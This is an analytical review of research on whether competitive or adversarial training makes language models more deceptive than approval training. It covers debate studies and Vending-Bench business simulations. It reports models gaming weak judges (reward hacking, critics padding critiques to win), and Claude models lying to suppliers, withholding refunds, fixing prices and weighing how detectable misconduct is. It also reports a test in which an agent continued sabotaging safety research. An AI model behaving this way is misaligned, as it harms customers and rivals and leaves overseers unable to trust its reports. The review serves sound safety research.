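Those gains were for a base model, which has had no post-training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, improved by only 2.0 points, and a model already trained to reason improved by 1.4. These smaller gains are more relevant to a developer adding games to an existing training process.

Liu and colleagues also tested their models against Gemini-2.0-Flash in an unfamiliar game called Truth and Deception. The base model won about 50% of its games. It won 83% after training on the negotiation game alone, and 80% after training on noughts and crosses alone, where neither player has anything to hide. An ordinary assistant version of the model, with no training from these games, won 76%. Most of the improvement seems to come from general competence, which many kinds of training can provide, rather than from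 learning to deceive.

The choice of opponent also mattered here. Against a fixed Gemini opponent, the model's win rate rose from zero to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than it did in self-play. Liu et al. conclude that the model had found weaknesses in Gemini to exploit and stopped learning much else. In the team games studied by He et al., by contrast, training one player against fixed Gemma gave the best results in unfamiliar games, and self-play broke down after about 90 updates. The two studies used different games and measured different things, so they don't settle which method teaches more general skills. Neither tested whether self-play produces deception that works on new opponents.

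The argument that competition adds risk depends on two claims. The first is that competition rewards exploiting what others believe, and the second is that what a model learns this way affects how it treats its overseers. Results from He et al. support the first claim, though the deception their model learned worked only on the opponent it had trained against. The best evidence for the second is the shift from false statements to partial lies in *AI-LieDar*, but that shift left the model about as truthful as before.

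## Experiments that try to separate competition from approval

He and colleagues had no copy of their model trained on approval alone, so they couldn't isolate the effect of competition. A few experiments come closer to doing that. Interpreting them requires a clear definition of "competition", because training on approval already looks like a contest in which annotators pick a winner from each pair of answers.

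Suppose two bakers enter a cake show, each working in her own kitchen, and a judge tastes both cakes. The bakers compete, but neither gains by studying the other, because her best entry is the cake the judge likes most, whoever else enters. Two lawyers at a trial compete in a stronger sense, because each can attack what the other has said. A claim that would persuade the jury on its own may fail once the other side answers it.

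Ordinary preference training compares answers only to measure approval, so it doesn't give the model an opponent to outwit. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer's chance of winning rises with its own score, whatever the other answer is, so the highest-scoring answer is the best entry against every rival. But the formula assumes that an answer's score doesn't depend on the answer it is compared with. A real judge may think less of a confident falsehood when the answer beside it contradicts it, and in that case the rival answer affects the judgment even though the rival never replies.

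### Two sales pitches from one model

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports that optimising language models for competitive success makes them less honest. The researchers gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a product description, a political candidate's biography or a news article. Each model used it to write two sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts, under instructions to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people who each chose between the two. The published examples of these people include fictional characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The researchers trained each model to imitate the message the majority preferred and the reasoning that produced that message.

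One model wrote both of the messages that El and Zou describe as coming from competing agents, and it wrote each without seeing the other or being able to reply to it. The messages competed only in being judged against each other, as in ordinary preference training. The main difference is that simulated shoppers and voters did the judging instead of annotators.

For each task, GPT-4o checked the trained models' messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. The table gives the share of messages it flagged. The last column is for a version of the trained model that also learned to predict what the audience thought.

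| Behaviour | Model | Before training | Imitating winners | Imitating winners and predicting thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Unsupported numbers in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
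| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts in posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Unsupported numbers in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Most of the rates rose, but the paper's headline figures are relative increases from low starting points. Its "188.6% more disinformation" is a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% in Qwen's posts. The 57% rise in Qwen's misrepresentation, from 0.91% to 1.43%, amounts to about five more pitches in 1,024. The trained model's pitches beat the original model's only 50.08% of the time, so whatever caused the extra misrepresentation hardly helped the model sell.

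Some of these behaviours also have little to do with exploiting beliefs. A campaign statement can promise to "take back" the country without giving anyone a false belief. El and Zou use "disinformation" to mean any number that the source doesn't contain. That includes a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80, but it would also include a harmless figure.

The results depended on the audience, as one would expect if the model was learning its audience's tastes. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, but on average, unsupported numbers in campaign statements didn't change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

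Real people also preferred the trained model's writing. El and Zou showed 38 respondents pairs of sales pitches, one from the original Llama and one from the version that had also learned to predict thoughts. The respondents chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. El and Zou's significance test treats these choices as independent, but each respondent made about 25 of them, so the result is less certain than the test suggests. El and Zou also didn't test whether the pitches had misled anyone.

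*Moloch's Bargain* did not include a non-competitive version of its experiment. The same 20 people could have rated each message on its own, and the researchers could have trained the model on the highest-rated messages. If misrepresentation had risen just as much, the contest would not have been the cause. Without that comparison, or one using correctness rewards as Wen and colleagues did, the paper is better evidence about training on approval than about competition.

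### Learning to predict the audience

The last column of the table allows a more useful comparison between two versions of the model that learned from the same kind of contest. One version also learned to predict the thoughts of all 20 audience members about each pair of messages, which adds direct training in evaluator modeling while holding the amount of competition constant.

The relative increase in flagged behaviour averaged about 29% across the ten rows for imitation alone and 34% with prediction. The rate was higher with prediction in six rows, lower in three and the same in one. Much of the gap between the averages comes from the row for unsupported numbers in Qwen's posts, and without it the averages are 16% and 17%. The average absolute increase was about one percentage point in both versions.

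The difference is clearer for the second audience, where the same averages are a fall of about 1% for imitation alone and a rise of about 17% with prediction. In their introduction, El and Zou call the effects of the two methods similar on average, which better fits their numbers for the first audience. When they discuss their results, they report steeper increases in harmful behaviour with prediction, which better fits their numbers for the second.

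If the difference is real, a model can become more harmful by learning more about its evaluators, even without facing a stronger opponent. That would support the view that the danger lies in evaluator modeling, however a model acquires it. But the predicted thoughts also added a large amount of training text, all written by GPT-4o-mini. El and Zou acknowledge that the model may have picked up the style of its simulated audience, which would then prefer messages that sounded like its own. Prediction also added only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points to the average win rate against the version without it.

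### Persuading a judge with and without an opponent

In debate experiments, two models argue for different answers to a question and can rebut each other, and a judge who knows less than they do picks an answer. In consultancy, a single model argues its case unopposed. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced consultancy as a "worst-case variant" of human-feedback training, in which the expert argues for the wrong answer half the time and the judge can't tell when. The model's goal in both formats is to win the judge's approval, and debate adds an opponent with the same goal.

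These studies test whether debate helps people supervise models that know more than they do. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had judges answer questions about short stories that only the debaters and consultants could read. A program checked whether each quotation came from the story. Human judges answered 60% of the questions correctly with no help, 78% after hearing a consultant and 88% after a debate. Language model judges answered 48%, 54% and 76% correctly.

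Khan and colleagues then made the speakers more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince a judge. As this pressure to win approval made speakers more persuasive, judges became less accurate with consultants, who argued unopposed, and more accurate with debaters, who argued against each other.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy on all nine. But when judges had the same information as the debaters, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering the question themselves.

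Consultancy is also easy to beat because its expert must defend a wrong answer half the time, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other researchers have criticised it as a benchmark for this reason. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore also looked at cases in which the model argued for the answer it would have chosen. Judges found the lone consultant about equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the model, judges were much better at spotting a wrong choice but somewhat more likely to reject a right one. A developer who rewarded a lone consultant for winning the judge's approval would therefore risk reinforcing its mistakes.

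Neither study trained models to win, but Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Starting from a Llama model with eight billion parameters, they trained one version as a debater against copies of itself and another as a consultant. Both learned to persuade the judge more often. Training the debater raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training the consultant had no clear effect on it.

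They also tested two formats that come between consultancy and debate, which helps to separate the two senses of competition.

| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's case separately, with the two scores then averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, written without sight of each other | 75% |
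| Debate | Both cases together, with a chance to reply | 77% |

Seven of the nine points of judge accuracy separating single consultancy from debate came from letting the judge see both sides, without either side replying to the other. Judges were also just as accurate after one-turn debates, where no reply is possible, as after two-turn debates. Most of the benefit therefore came from a form of competition in which the sides don't respond to each other, though they did have to give opposite answers.

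The opponent seems to have mattered more for what the models learned. By the end of training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words from the story than at the start. The consultant's contained 70% fewer, though that change was barely statistically significant, and nearly all the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim looks weaker beside a well-supported one, so training against a rival discourages tricks that work on a judge who hears only one side.

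### Adding an opponent to approval training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is the closest test so far of approval alone against approval plus an opponent. They trained a Gemini model to solve hard mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model, frozen throughout, judged whether each solution was right. In the approval-only version, the solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that it won. In the debate version, a copy of the solver wrote a critique of the solution, and the judge read both before voting. If six votes went to the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

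With approval alone, the reward kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell, because the solver was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% with approval alone and 77.3% when a program rewarded correct answers directly. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the solver exploited it sooner, but another round of debate made up for this.

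On this evidence, adding competition could reduce risk. Both versions started from the same model and used the same judge, and the one with competition exploited the judge less. The comparison is imperfect because the debate version learned at a quarter of the rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training alone could have delayed the exploitation, though it is a weaker explanation for the higher peak.

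The critic's behaviour is more worrying. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer critiques. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They think that without some such restriction, exploiting the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training.

The reason is how the critic is rewarded. If the solver is right three quarters of the time and the judge makes no mistakes, the critic can average at most 0.25. It can earn more only by making a correct solution look wrong. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but doing so still lowered its reward. Because the solver and critic shared one set of parameters, the model that learned to solve problems honestly also had an incentive to mislead the judge when it acted as critic.

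Another team had a worse outcome from a similar design. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that debate training made the solver more accurate, but that the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues add that the starting model could already solve most of the problems, so its developers had restricted how long it could reason. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls preventing such exploitation an open challenge. Its title also suggests that weak model judges may be poor substitutes for human overseers.

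A critic may be able to help a judge without being assigned to oppose the solution. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree or disagree as it saw fit, and compared this with a lone model defending its own answer. No model had to argue for something false. On three of five pairs of models, the critic reduced how often the judge approved wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how often it rejected right ones. On the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising mistakes, and it didn't help. Rebuttals made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues didn't train the models, but their results suggest that a developer could get much of the protection from an independent second opinion, without rewarding any model for winning.

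### What the persuader has learned

Someone worried about competition can object that these experiments all measure how well the judge does, and a better-informed judge doesn't imply a less capable persuader. If the buyer of the house with the leaking roof brings a surveyor, he will hear about the leak, but the seller will be no worse at hiding it from the next buyer who comes alone.

Every debate in Arnesen and colleagues' study assigned one side the wrong answer, so the debaters often practiced defending falsehoods. Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The researchers also measured how often different versions of each model persuaded the judge used in training and an untrained GPT-4o judge. The correlation between the two rates was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. Debaters had apparently learned something that worked more widely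 than what consultants learned, which was more specific to the training judge.

Arnesen and colleagues find this encouraging because arguments that persuade many judges are more likely to be informative. That is reasonable when the overseer hears both sides. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone overseeing a model in use is often deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as in consultancy. In that setting, a debater that has learned to persuade judges in general might be more dangerous than a consultant that has learned one judge's quirks.

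Khan and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring because their more persuasive debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. But a model can do that and still get better at defending wrong answers. The direct test would measure how often a debate-trained model, with its opponent removed, convinces a judge of something false, compared with a model trained on approval alone. If the debate-trained model did so more often, competition would have lowered the risk while the opponent was present and raised it afterwards. Arnesen and colleagues tested their debaters only in debates, so they did not run this test.

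### One negotiation game with three rewards

Another way to isolate competition is to keep the game the same and change how much the players' interests conflict. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, did this with Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide some books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items. After discussing a split, both secretly submit what they want to take, and if the two proposals don't fit together, both score zero. If a player's own items are worth X points to it and the other player's are worth Y points to the other, the player's reward is

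X + λY

With λ = 1, the players are rewarded for their combined total, so they benefit from cooperating. With λ = 0, each player is rewarded only for its own items but still needs a deal. With λ = −1, the game is zero-sum.

Liao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play 500 games against itself, trained it on the dialogues with above-average rewards, and repeated this up to ten times. Average scores rose from 0.7 to 12.1 in the cooperative version and from 0.4 to 5.8 in the version with λ = 0. The models also improved greatly when playing with humans.

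GPT-4 checked each message for lies about point values, impossible proposals and proposals that contradicted what the players had agreed. The share of messages with any of these faults fell from 27% to 6% in the λ = 0 version and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative version. If conflicting interests teach a model to lie, the λ = 0 version should have become less honest than the cooperative one, but the two improved by similar amounts. However, an earlier study of the same game, with much smaller networks, found that self-play increased lying.

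The two results are so similar partly because both models were mainly learning the rules. At first, GPT-3.5 reached a valid deal with itself in only 6.8% of games, often because it invented items or forgot what it had been offered. Liao and colleagues attribute nearly all the improvement to reaching more deals, and found little sign of better negotiating. Their check counted lies together with honest mistakes, so a larger fall in mistakes could hide a rise in deliberate lying. It also would not have caught a player that didn't reveal its values. Dialogues grew longer in the cooperative version, where the models often shared their exact values, and shorter with λ = 0.

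The strictly competitive version should have been the most informative, but training failed. The model got better at reaching deals with itself because both copies adopted an odd convention of submitting what the other player should receive, which made their proposals compatible. It did not improve against GPT-4, and it failed to reach a deal in about 95% of preliminary games with people.

The reward may explain much of this. If a deal gives one player 6 points and the other 4, then with λ = −1 their rewards are 2 and −2, so the second player would do better to refuse and take zero. One side has a reason to block any uneven split, so changing λ from 0 to −1 also removes the incentive to negotiate. Strict competition produced so few games with a positive reward that Liao and colleagues had to add deals worth zero to the training data.

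All three versions used rewards computed from the game, so the experiment compares competition with cooperation and doesn't directly test training on approval. It could still show whether sharper conflict leads to more lying if λ were set to a value that kept deals worthwhile. With λ = −0.5, the same split would give the players rewards of 4 and 1. Both would gain from agreeing, but each would also gain from leaving the other with less.

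## A developer that added and then removed training against adversarial agents

According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 "had training that focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". The company found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", so it left the training out of Claude Opus 4.8, which it released in May 2026.

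This supports the view that competition adds risk more directly than a small model's record at Werewolf does. But most of the public evidence about what changed comes from a business simulation, in which the models deceived customers, suppliers and rivals, not overseers.

### A simulated vending business

The simulation is Vending-Bench, built by the San Francisco startup Andon Labs. In it, language models run a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested whether a model could keep doing these simple tasks sensibly over a very long period, and found that results varied widely.

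In Vending-Bench 2, the model starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year, finding suppliers by email and negotiating with them. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that the new version added adversarial suppliers, so even a model playing alone has to deal with parties that try to cheat it.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money. The Japanese site TechFeed explains that each model knows its rivals are AI systems but not which ones, because they use human pseudonyms. Customers nearly always buy the cheapest option, which gives the models a reason to agree on prices. A model can also report a rival for unfair behaviour.

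Andon Labs uses both versions to test finished models, whose parameters don't change as they play. Under the instructions, the model will be judged "solely on your bank account balance" and should "do what it takes to maximize profits". Anthropic considers this wording an unusually direct invitation to pursue a single goal, though it isn't certain how much the wording matters.

### What changed in Opus 4.8

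The misconduct began before Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, lied to suppliers about exclusivity and asked rivals to match its prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. It finished with an average of just over $8,000, according to Futurism, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500.

In one case Anthropic describes, Opus 4.6 had promised a customer called Bonnie a refund of $3.50 but hadn't sent it. The model considered telling her that the payment had gone through, but rejected this as dishonest and likely to bring more emails. It then considered not replying, because she would "probably give up". It decided to pay, then changed its mind because "every dollar matters".

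Keeping Bonnie's money exploits her beliefs, since she stops asking only if she believes the refund is coming or not worth pursuing. Price-fixing does not need to exploit beliefs. The members of a cartel know what they have agreed, and customers would pay more even if they knew about the agreement, because nobody offers a lower price. A fall in price-fixing is therefore weaker evidence than a fall in lying that a model has stopped exploiting beliefs.

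Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these behaviours, the company found only price-fixing in Opus 4.8, and less of it.

After Anthropic removed the training, the deception Andon Labs had been looking for disappeared, but cartels remained. Anderson, who forecasts that competitive training could make models exploitative, is therefore only partly right in writing that the behaviours "disappeared". In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, but colluded anyway and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also often threatened rivals with a price war if they didn't keep to the agreed prices.

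When Opus 4.8 refused to collude, it seemed to do so because of the possible consequences. In one case it called collusion "risky and probably against the rules". An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused on the grounds that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. If Opus 4.8 behaved better mainly because it expected punishment, it might behave worse when it expected nobody to notice.

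The new version also earned less. The table gives the final balances Anthropic reports at two settings for how much the model reasons before acting.

| Reasoning setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Anthropic says Opus 4.8 earned less because it was more susceptible to scammers and worse at negotiating. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. Opus 4.7 also bargained suppliers down to about half the price Opus 4.8 accepted.

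Some of Opus 4.8's other failures had little to do with opponents. It often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. At the Max setting, it produced about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so the system had to condense its earlier work more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects it forgot things as a result. Opus 4.8 earned 73% less than Opus 4.7 at Max but 27% less at the High setting, so poor memory may explain much of the larger gap at Max.

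Still, the scams point to a real drawback of removing the training. To spot a fraudulent supplier, a model has to infer what the supplier wants it to believe and why. It could use the same skill to predict what a supplier would believe about a made-up rival offer. A developer may therefore find it hard to teach a model to resist deception without also teaching it to deceive.

Opus 4.8 was also less resistant to some attempts to hijack it through instructions hidden in the material it was working with. In tests where the models operated a computer with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, 7.14% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with 0.46% against Opus 4.7. But in similar tests with a web browser, attempts succeeded less often against Opus 4.8 (31.5%) than against Opus 4.7 (40.0%), perhaps because the testers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7. Anthropic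 doesn't link either result to the removed training. If there is a link, the training may have reduced the risk of hijacking, which also takes a model out of its overseers' control, while increasing another risk.

### Deception in later models

Deceptive tactics returned in Claude Fable 5, which Andon Labs tested in June 2026. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that the model falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. The model also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

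In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, while Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. If both models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents. That gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its emails that were about coordination was also more than twice Opus 4.8's.

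Fable 5 didn't profit much from its deceptive behavior. It finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena, and earned less than Opus 4.7 when playing alone. A model can therefore behave deceptively in a competition without being good at winning it.

In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". It later considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depended less on how harmful an act was than on how easily someone could detect it, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

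The much smaller model that He and colleagues trained on games also shifted towards deception that others couldn't disprove. Overseers can correct only the misconduct they find, so a model that chooses its misconduct by how detectable it is would be a problem for them. But the evidence that Fable 5 does this is Andon Labs' interpretation of a few of its choices, not an experiment that varied the chance of detection.

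Claude Opus 5, released in July, also invented quotes from competing suppliers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model paid only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs. It broke 11 truces, while OpenAI's model broke two and Moonshot AI's Kimi broke one. Breaking a truce can be belief exploitation, because a rival that expects the truce to hold will keep its prices high and lose customers to the model that cuts prices first.

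Opus 5 did well, unlike Fable 5. Its average balance when playing alone was about $11,182, the highest on the leaderboard, according to TechFeed. In the Arena round on 24 July, it came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol (about $7,400) and ahead of Kimi K3 (about $3,200).

These later results could support either side of the dispute. After removing the training from Opus 4.8, Anthropic was working on new training to improve business skills while keeping the model's behaviour ethical. If Fable 5 or Opus 5 received training against adversarial agents, their conduct would strengthen the case that such training causes deception. If neither did, something else can cause deception too. Anthropic describes Opus 5's training only as "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning", which doesn't settle whether it included adversarial agents.

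### Rivals, users and overseers

In Vending-Bench, lying to a supplier helps the model reach the goal in its instructions. The model resembles a salesman who cheats customers to meet his employer's target but may still be honest with his employer. The removed training would bear directly on oversight only if it affected how the model treats the people who instruct and check it.

Opus 4.8 was more honest with users than Opus 4.7. Anthropic had another model probe each model's behaviour in about 2,600 simulated sessions, and Opus 4.8 scored significantly better on most measures of honesty. In a separate test of overconfidence, it behaved badly a tenth as often as Opus 4.7. It was also the first Claude model that never passed on flawed results uncritically in a test for that fault. Cases in which its private reasoning gave a misleading picture of its answer, or vice versa, fell by more than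 half.

If training against adversaries had made Opus 4.7 less honest in general, we would expect removing that training to produce gains like these. But Anthropic doesn't attribute the gains to the removal, and other causes are plausible. For example, Opus 4.8 gave fewer wrong answers on tests of factual knowledge mainly because it more often declined to answer when it was uncertain. A developer can train a model to do that without changing how it treats opponents.

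Opus 5 is evidence against a close connection between deceiving rivals and deceiving users. It invented quotes and broke truces in the Arena, but Anthropic rates it as its most aligned model on the same kind of automated audit and found it at least as good as recent models on measures of misleading users. It may treat competition as a setting with different rules, as an honest person does when bluffing at poker.

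The audit could also have missed something. When Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to review the assessment of Opus 5, Mythos 5 recommended acknowledging that the audit had limited coverage of settings with several agents. Anthropic's review of Opus 5's training also found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. In one, it guessed the answer to a visual puzzle and then presented an analysis it had never carried out.

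The UK AI Security Institute ran a test that bears more directly on how a model treats its overseers. It had Opus 4.8 act as a research agent at an AI company and checked whether the model would compromise safety research there. The model never did so on its own initiative, and the institute judged its behaviour similar to Opus 4.7's. When the testers gave each model a record that appeared to show it had already begun compromising the research, Opus 4.8 actively continued 1% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did.

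Removing the training therefore made no visible difference to this kind of behaviour. But Opus 4.7 already had the best possible result on the second measure, so the comparison couldn't have shown an improvement there. The institute tested an early version of Opus 4.8, and both models could often distinguish the institute's tests from real use.

Opus 4.8 still speculated about its graders after Anthropic removed the training against adversarial agents, so whatever encouraged that speculation didn't depend on that training.

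A more direct test would add an overseer to the vending business. At the end of the simulated year, somebody acting as the owner could ask each model which refunds it had promised but not paid, and compare its answers with the record. If Opus 4.7 concealed more than Opus 4.8, even though honesty could no longer cost it money, that would suggest its dishonesty extended beyond the people it was trying to profit from.

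### What Anthropic removed

In an ablation, machine-learning researchers remove one component and keep everything else the same, so that any change must come from that component. Anthropic's experience comes closest to an ablation of adversarial training in a commercial model, but it falls well short of one.

Anthropic removed training in business skills and training against adversarial agents together, and the public account doesn't separate their effects. Training in business skills could teach a model to withhold refunds by rewarding higher profits, even without an opponent.

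Opus 4.8 differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways, including how much it reasoned and how well it performed on most other tests. Anthropic may have compared versions of a model that differed only in this training before concluding that the training contributed to dishonesty. But it doesn't explain how it reached that conclusion, or say whether the dishonesty was towards users or only towards other parties in business tasks.

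The misconduct of Opus 4.6 suggests that the training in Opus 4.7 wasn't the only cause, unless Opus 4.6 had received similar training. Anthropic doesn't say whether it had, but lists reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback among the methods it used to train Opus 4.6, so either side's explanation remains possible.

The test is also competitive, and its instructions tell the model to care only about profit. A model that lies under those conditions may not lie elsewhere, especially if it recognises that no real people will be harmed. In one case, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 also often recognised that it was in a simulation.

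Anthropic hasn't said whether the training was self-play, or even whether it rewarded the model for beating anyone. "Robustness against adversarial agents" could describe a negotiation in which the model's reward rises as its opponent's falls, which would be competitive training. It could equally describe an exercise in which a fixed program offers the model a fraudulent deal and the model is rewarded for refusing. In that case, any dishonesty that followed would be a side effect of learning to avoid being exploited.

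Other public information is little help because it shows only the cooperative training of subagents that Anderson describes. Much of what Anthropic reports about Opus 5's work with other agents also concerns how well teams of agents search for information or write programs.

Cooperation between agents can also mislead overseers. The review by Mythos 5 cited internal reports and early measurements suggesting that Opus 5, when coordinating other agents, could relay their claims to users without checking them. Anthropic plans to include such settings in future assessments.

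## Whether the two kinds of training overlap, add up or amplify each other

Even a clean ablation of Opus 4.7 would have shown only what training against adversarial agents does to a model that has also had every other kind of training. But the argument is that competition adds little because human-feedback training has already taught the same thing. To test that, researchers also need to know what competition does to a model without human-feedback training.

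### Four versions of one model

Suppose researchers take a model that has only learned to imitate good answers and make four versions of it. One gets human-feedback training, one gets competitive training, one gets both and one gets neither. To keep total training equal, they replace any missing part with something neutral, such as arithmetic problems that a program marks. They give every version the same tasks, in which the evaluator is known to overlook a certain mistake, and count how often each version exploits that oversight. The rates in this table are invented for illustration.

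| | No competitive training | Competitive training |
|---|---|---|
| No human-feedback training | 5% | 10% |
| Human-feedback training | 20% | 22%, 25% or 40% |

On its own, human-feedback training adds 15 points to the 5% starting rate, and competitive training adds 5. If the effects simply add up, the version with both will score 25%. A lower score, such as 22%, means that the effects overlap, and a higher one, such as 40%, means that they amplify each other. The size of the departure from simple addition is

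interaction = R(both) − R(feedback) − R(competition) + R(neither)

*Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection*, a paper on epidemiology, calls the same sum an interaction contrast. The marginal risk of competition is its effect on its own plus the interaction:

marginal risk = R(competition) − R(neither) + interaction

| Rate with both | Interaction | Marginal risk of competition |
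|---|---|---|
| 22% (overlap) | −3 points | 2 points |
| 25% (addition) | 0 points | 5 points |
| 40% (amplification) | +15 points | 20 points |

Researchers have to say whether they are comparing differences or ratios, because the choice can determine whether they find an interaction. In the amplification case, competition doubles the rate from 5% to 10% without human-feedback training and from 20% to 40% with it. Comparing ratios would show no interaction, even though this is the most dangerous of the three cases. *Estimation of causal effect measures with the R-package stdReg* mentions the argument that differences are more useful than ratios for judging how much an intervention matters to public health. The same reasoning applies here, since over 10,000 opportunities, doubling a 5% rate adds 500 incidents, while doubling a 20% rate adds 2,000.

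With about 190 tasks per version, a standard significance test would have an 80% chance of detecting amplification this large, but it would need about 4,000 per version to have the same chance of detecting the 3-point overlap. Adding tasks also doesn't reduce differences between training runs. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B five times in the same way, and its scores for misaligned behaviour ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. With differences like that, researchers would have to train many copies of each version to detect a 3-point effect.

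### Why each result could occur

The two kinds of training would overlap if human-feedback training had already taught the model most of what a game could teach. For example, a model that already tracks what its evaluators can see would gain little from learning to track what a villager in the game can see.

The two kinds of training can also overlap because one has already raised the rate of deception close to its maximum. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) reports that when raters saw only part of an agent's record, reinforcement learning for success raised deception to nearly 100% on every task, so competition could add almost nothing. But the researchers' own training method brought deception close to zero on the same tasks, so training on approval does not always raise deception this high.

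The effects would roughly add up if the two kinds of training taught unrelated things. For example, human-feedback training might teach a model to gloss over failed steps, and competitive training might teach it to make doubtful claims that nobody can check. The total would still be slightly below 25%, because some tasks would offer both opportunities. If the two causes were independent, it would be 24.2% (1 − 0.80 × 0.90 / 0.95). A small negative interaction therefore doesn't prove that both kinds of training taught the same thing.

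The two kinds of training would amplify each other if each supplied something the other lacked. Suppose that a model exploits an evaluator only if it tries to and has the skill to succeed. Suppose also that human-feedback training teaches it to aim for a good verdict, which raises the share of tasks in which it tries from 10% to 40%, and that competitive training raises the share of attempts that succeed from 50% to 100%. The model would then exploit the evaluator in 5% of tasks with neither kind of training, 20% with human feedback alone, 10% with competition alone and 40% with both.

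Competition could also lower the total, as it did when Kenton and colleagues added a critic who pointed out mistakes to the judge. If the version trained both ways scored 15%, the interaction would be −10 points and the marginal risk would be −5 points.

### A skill or a disposition

In the amplification example, competition gives the model a skill, which doesn't harm an overseer until the model has some reason to use it on them. Competition could also make the model more inclined to profit from other people's mistakes, and that disposition could cause harm straight away.

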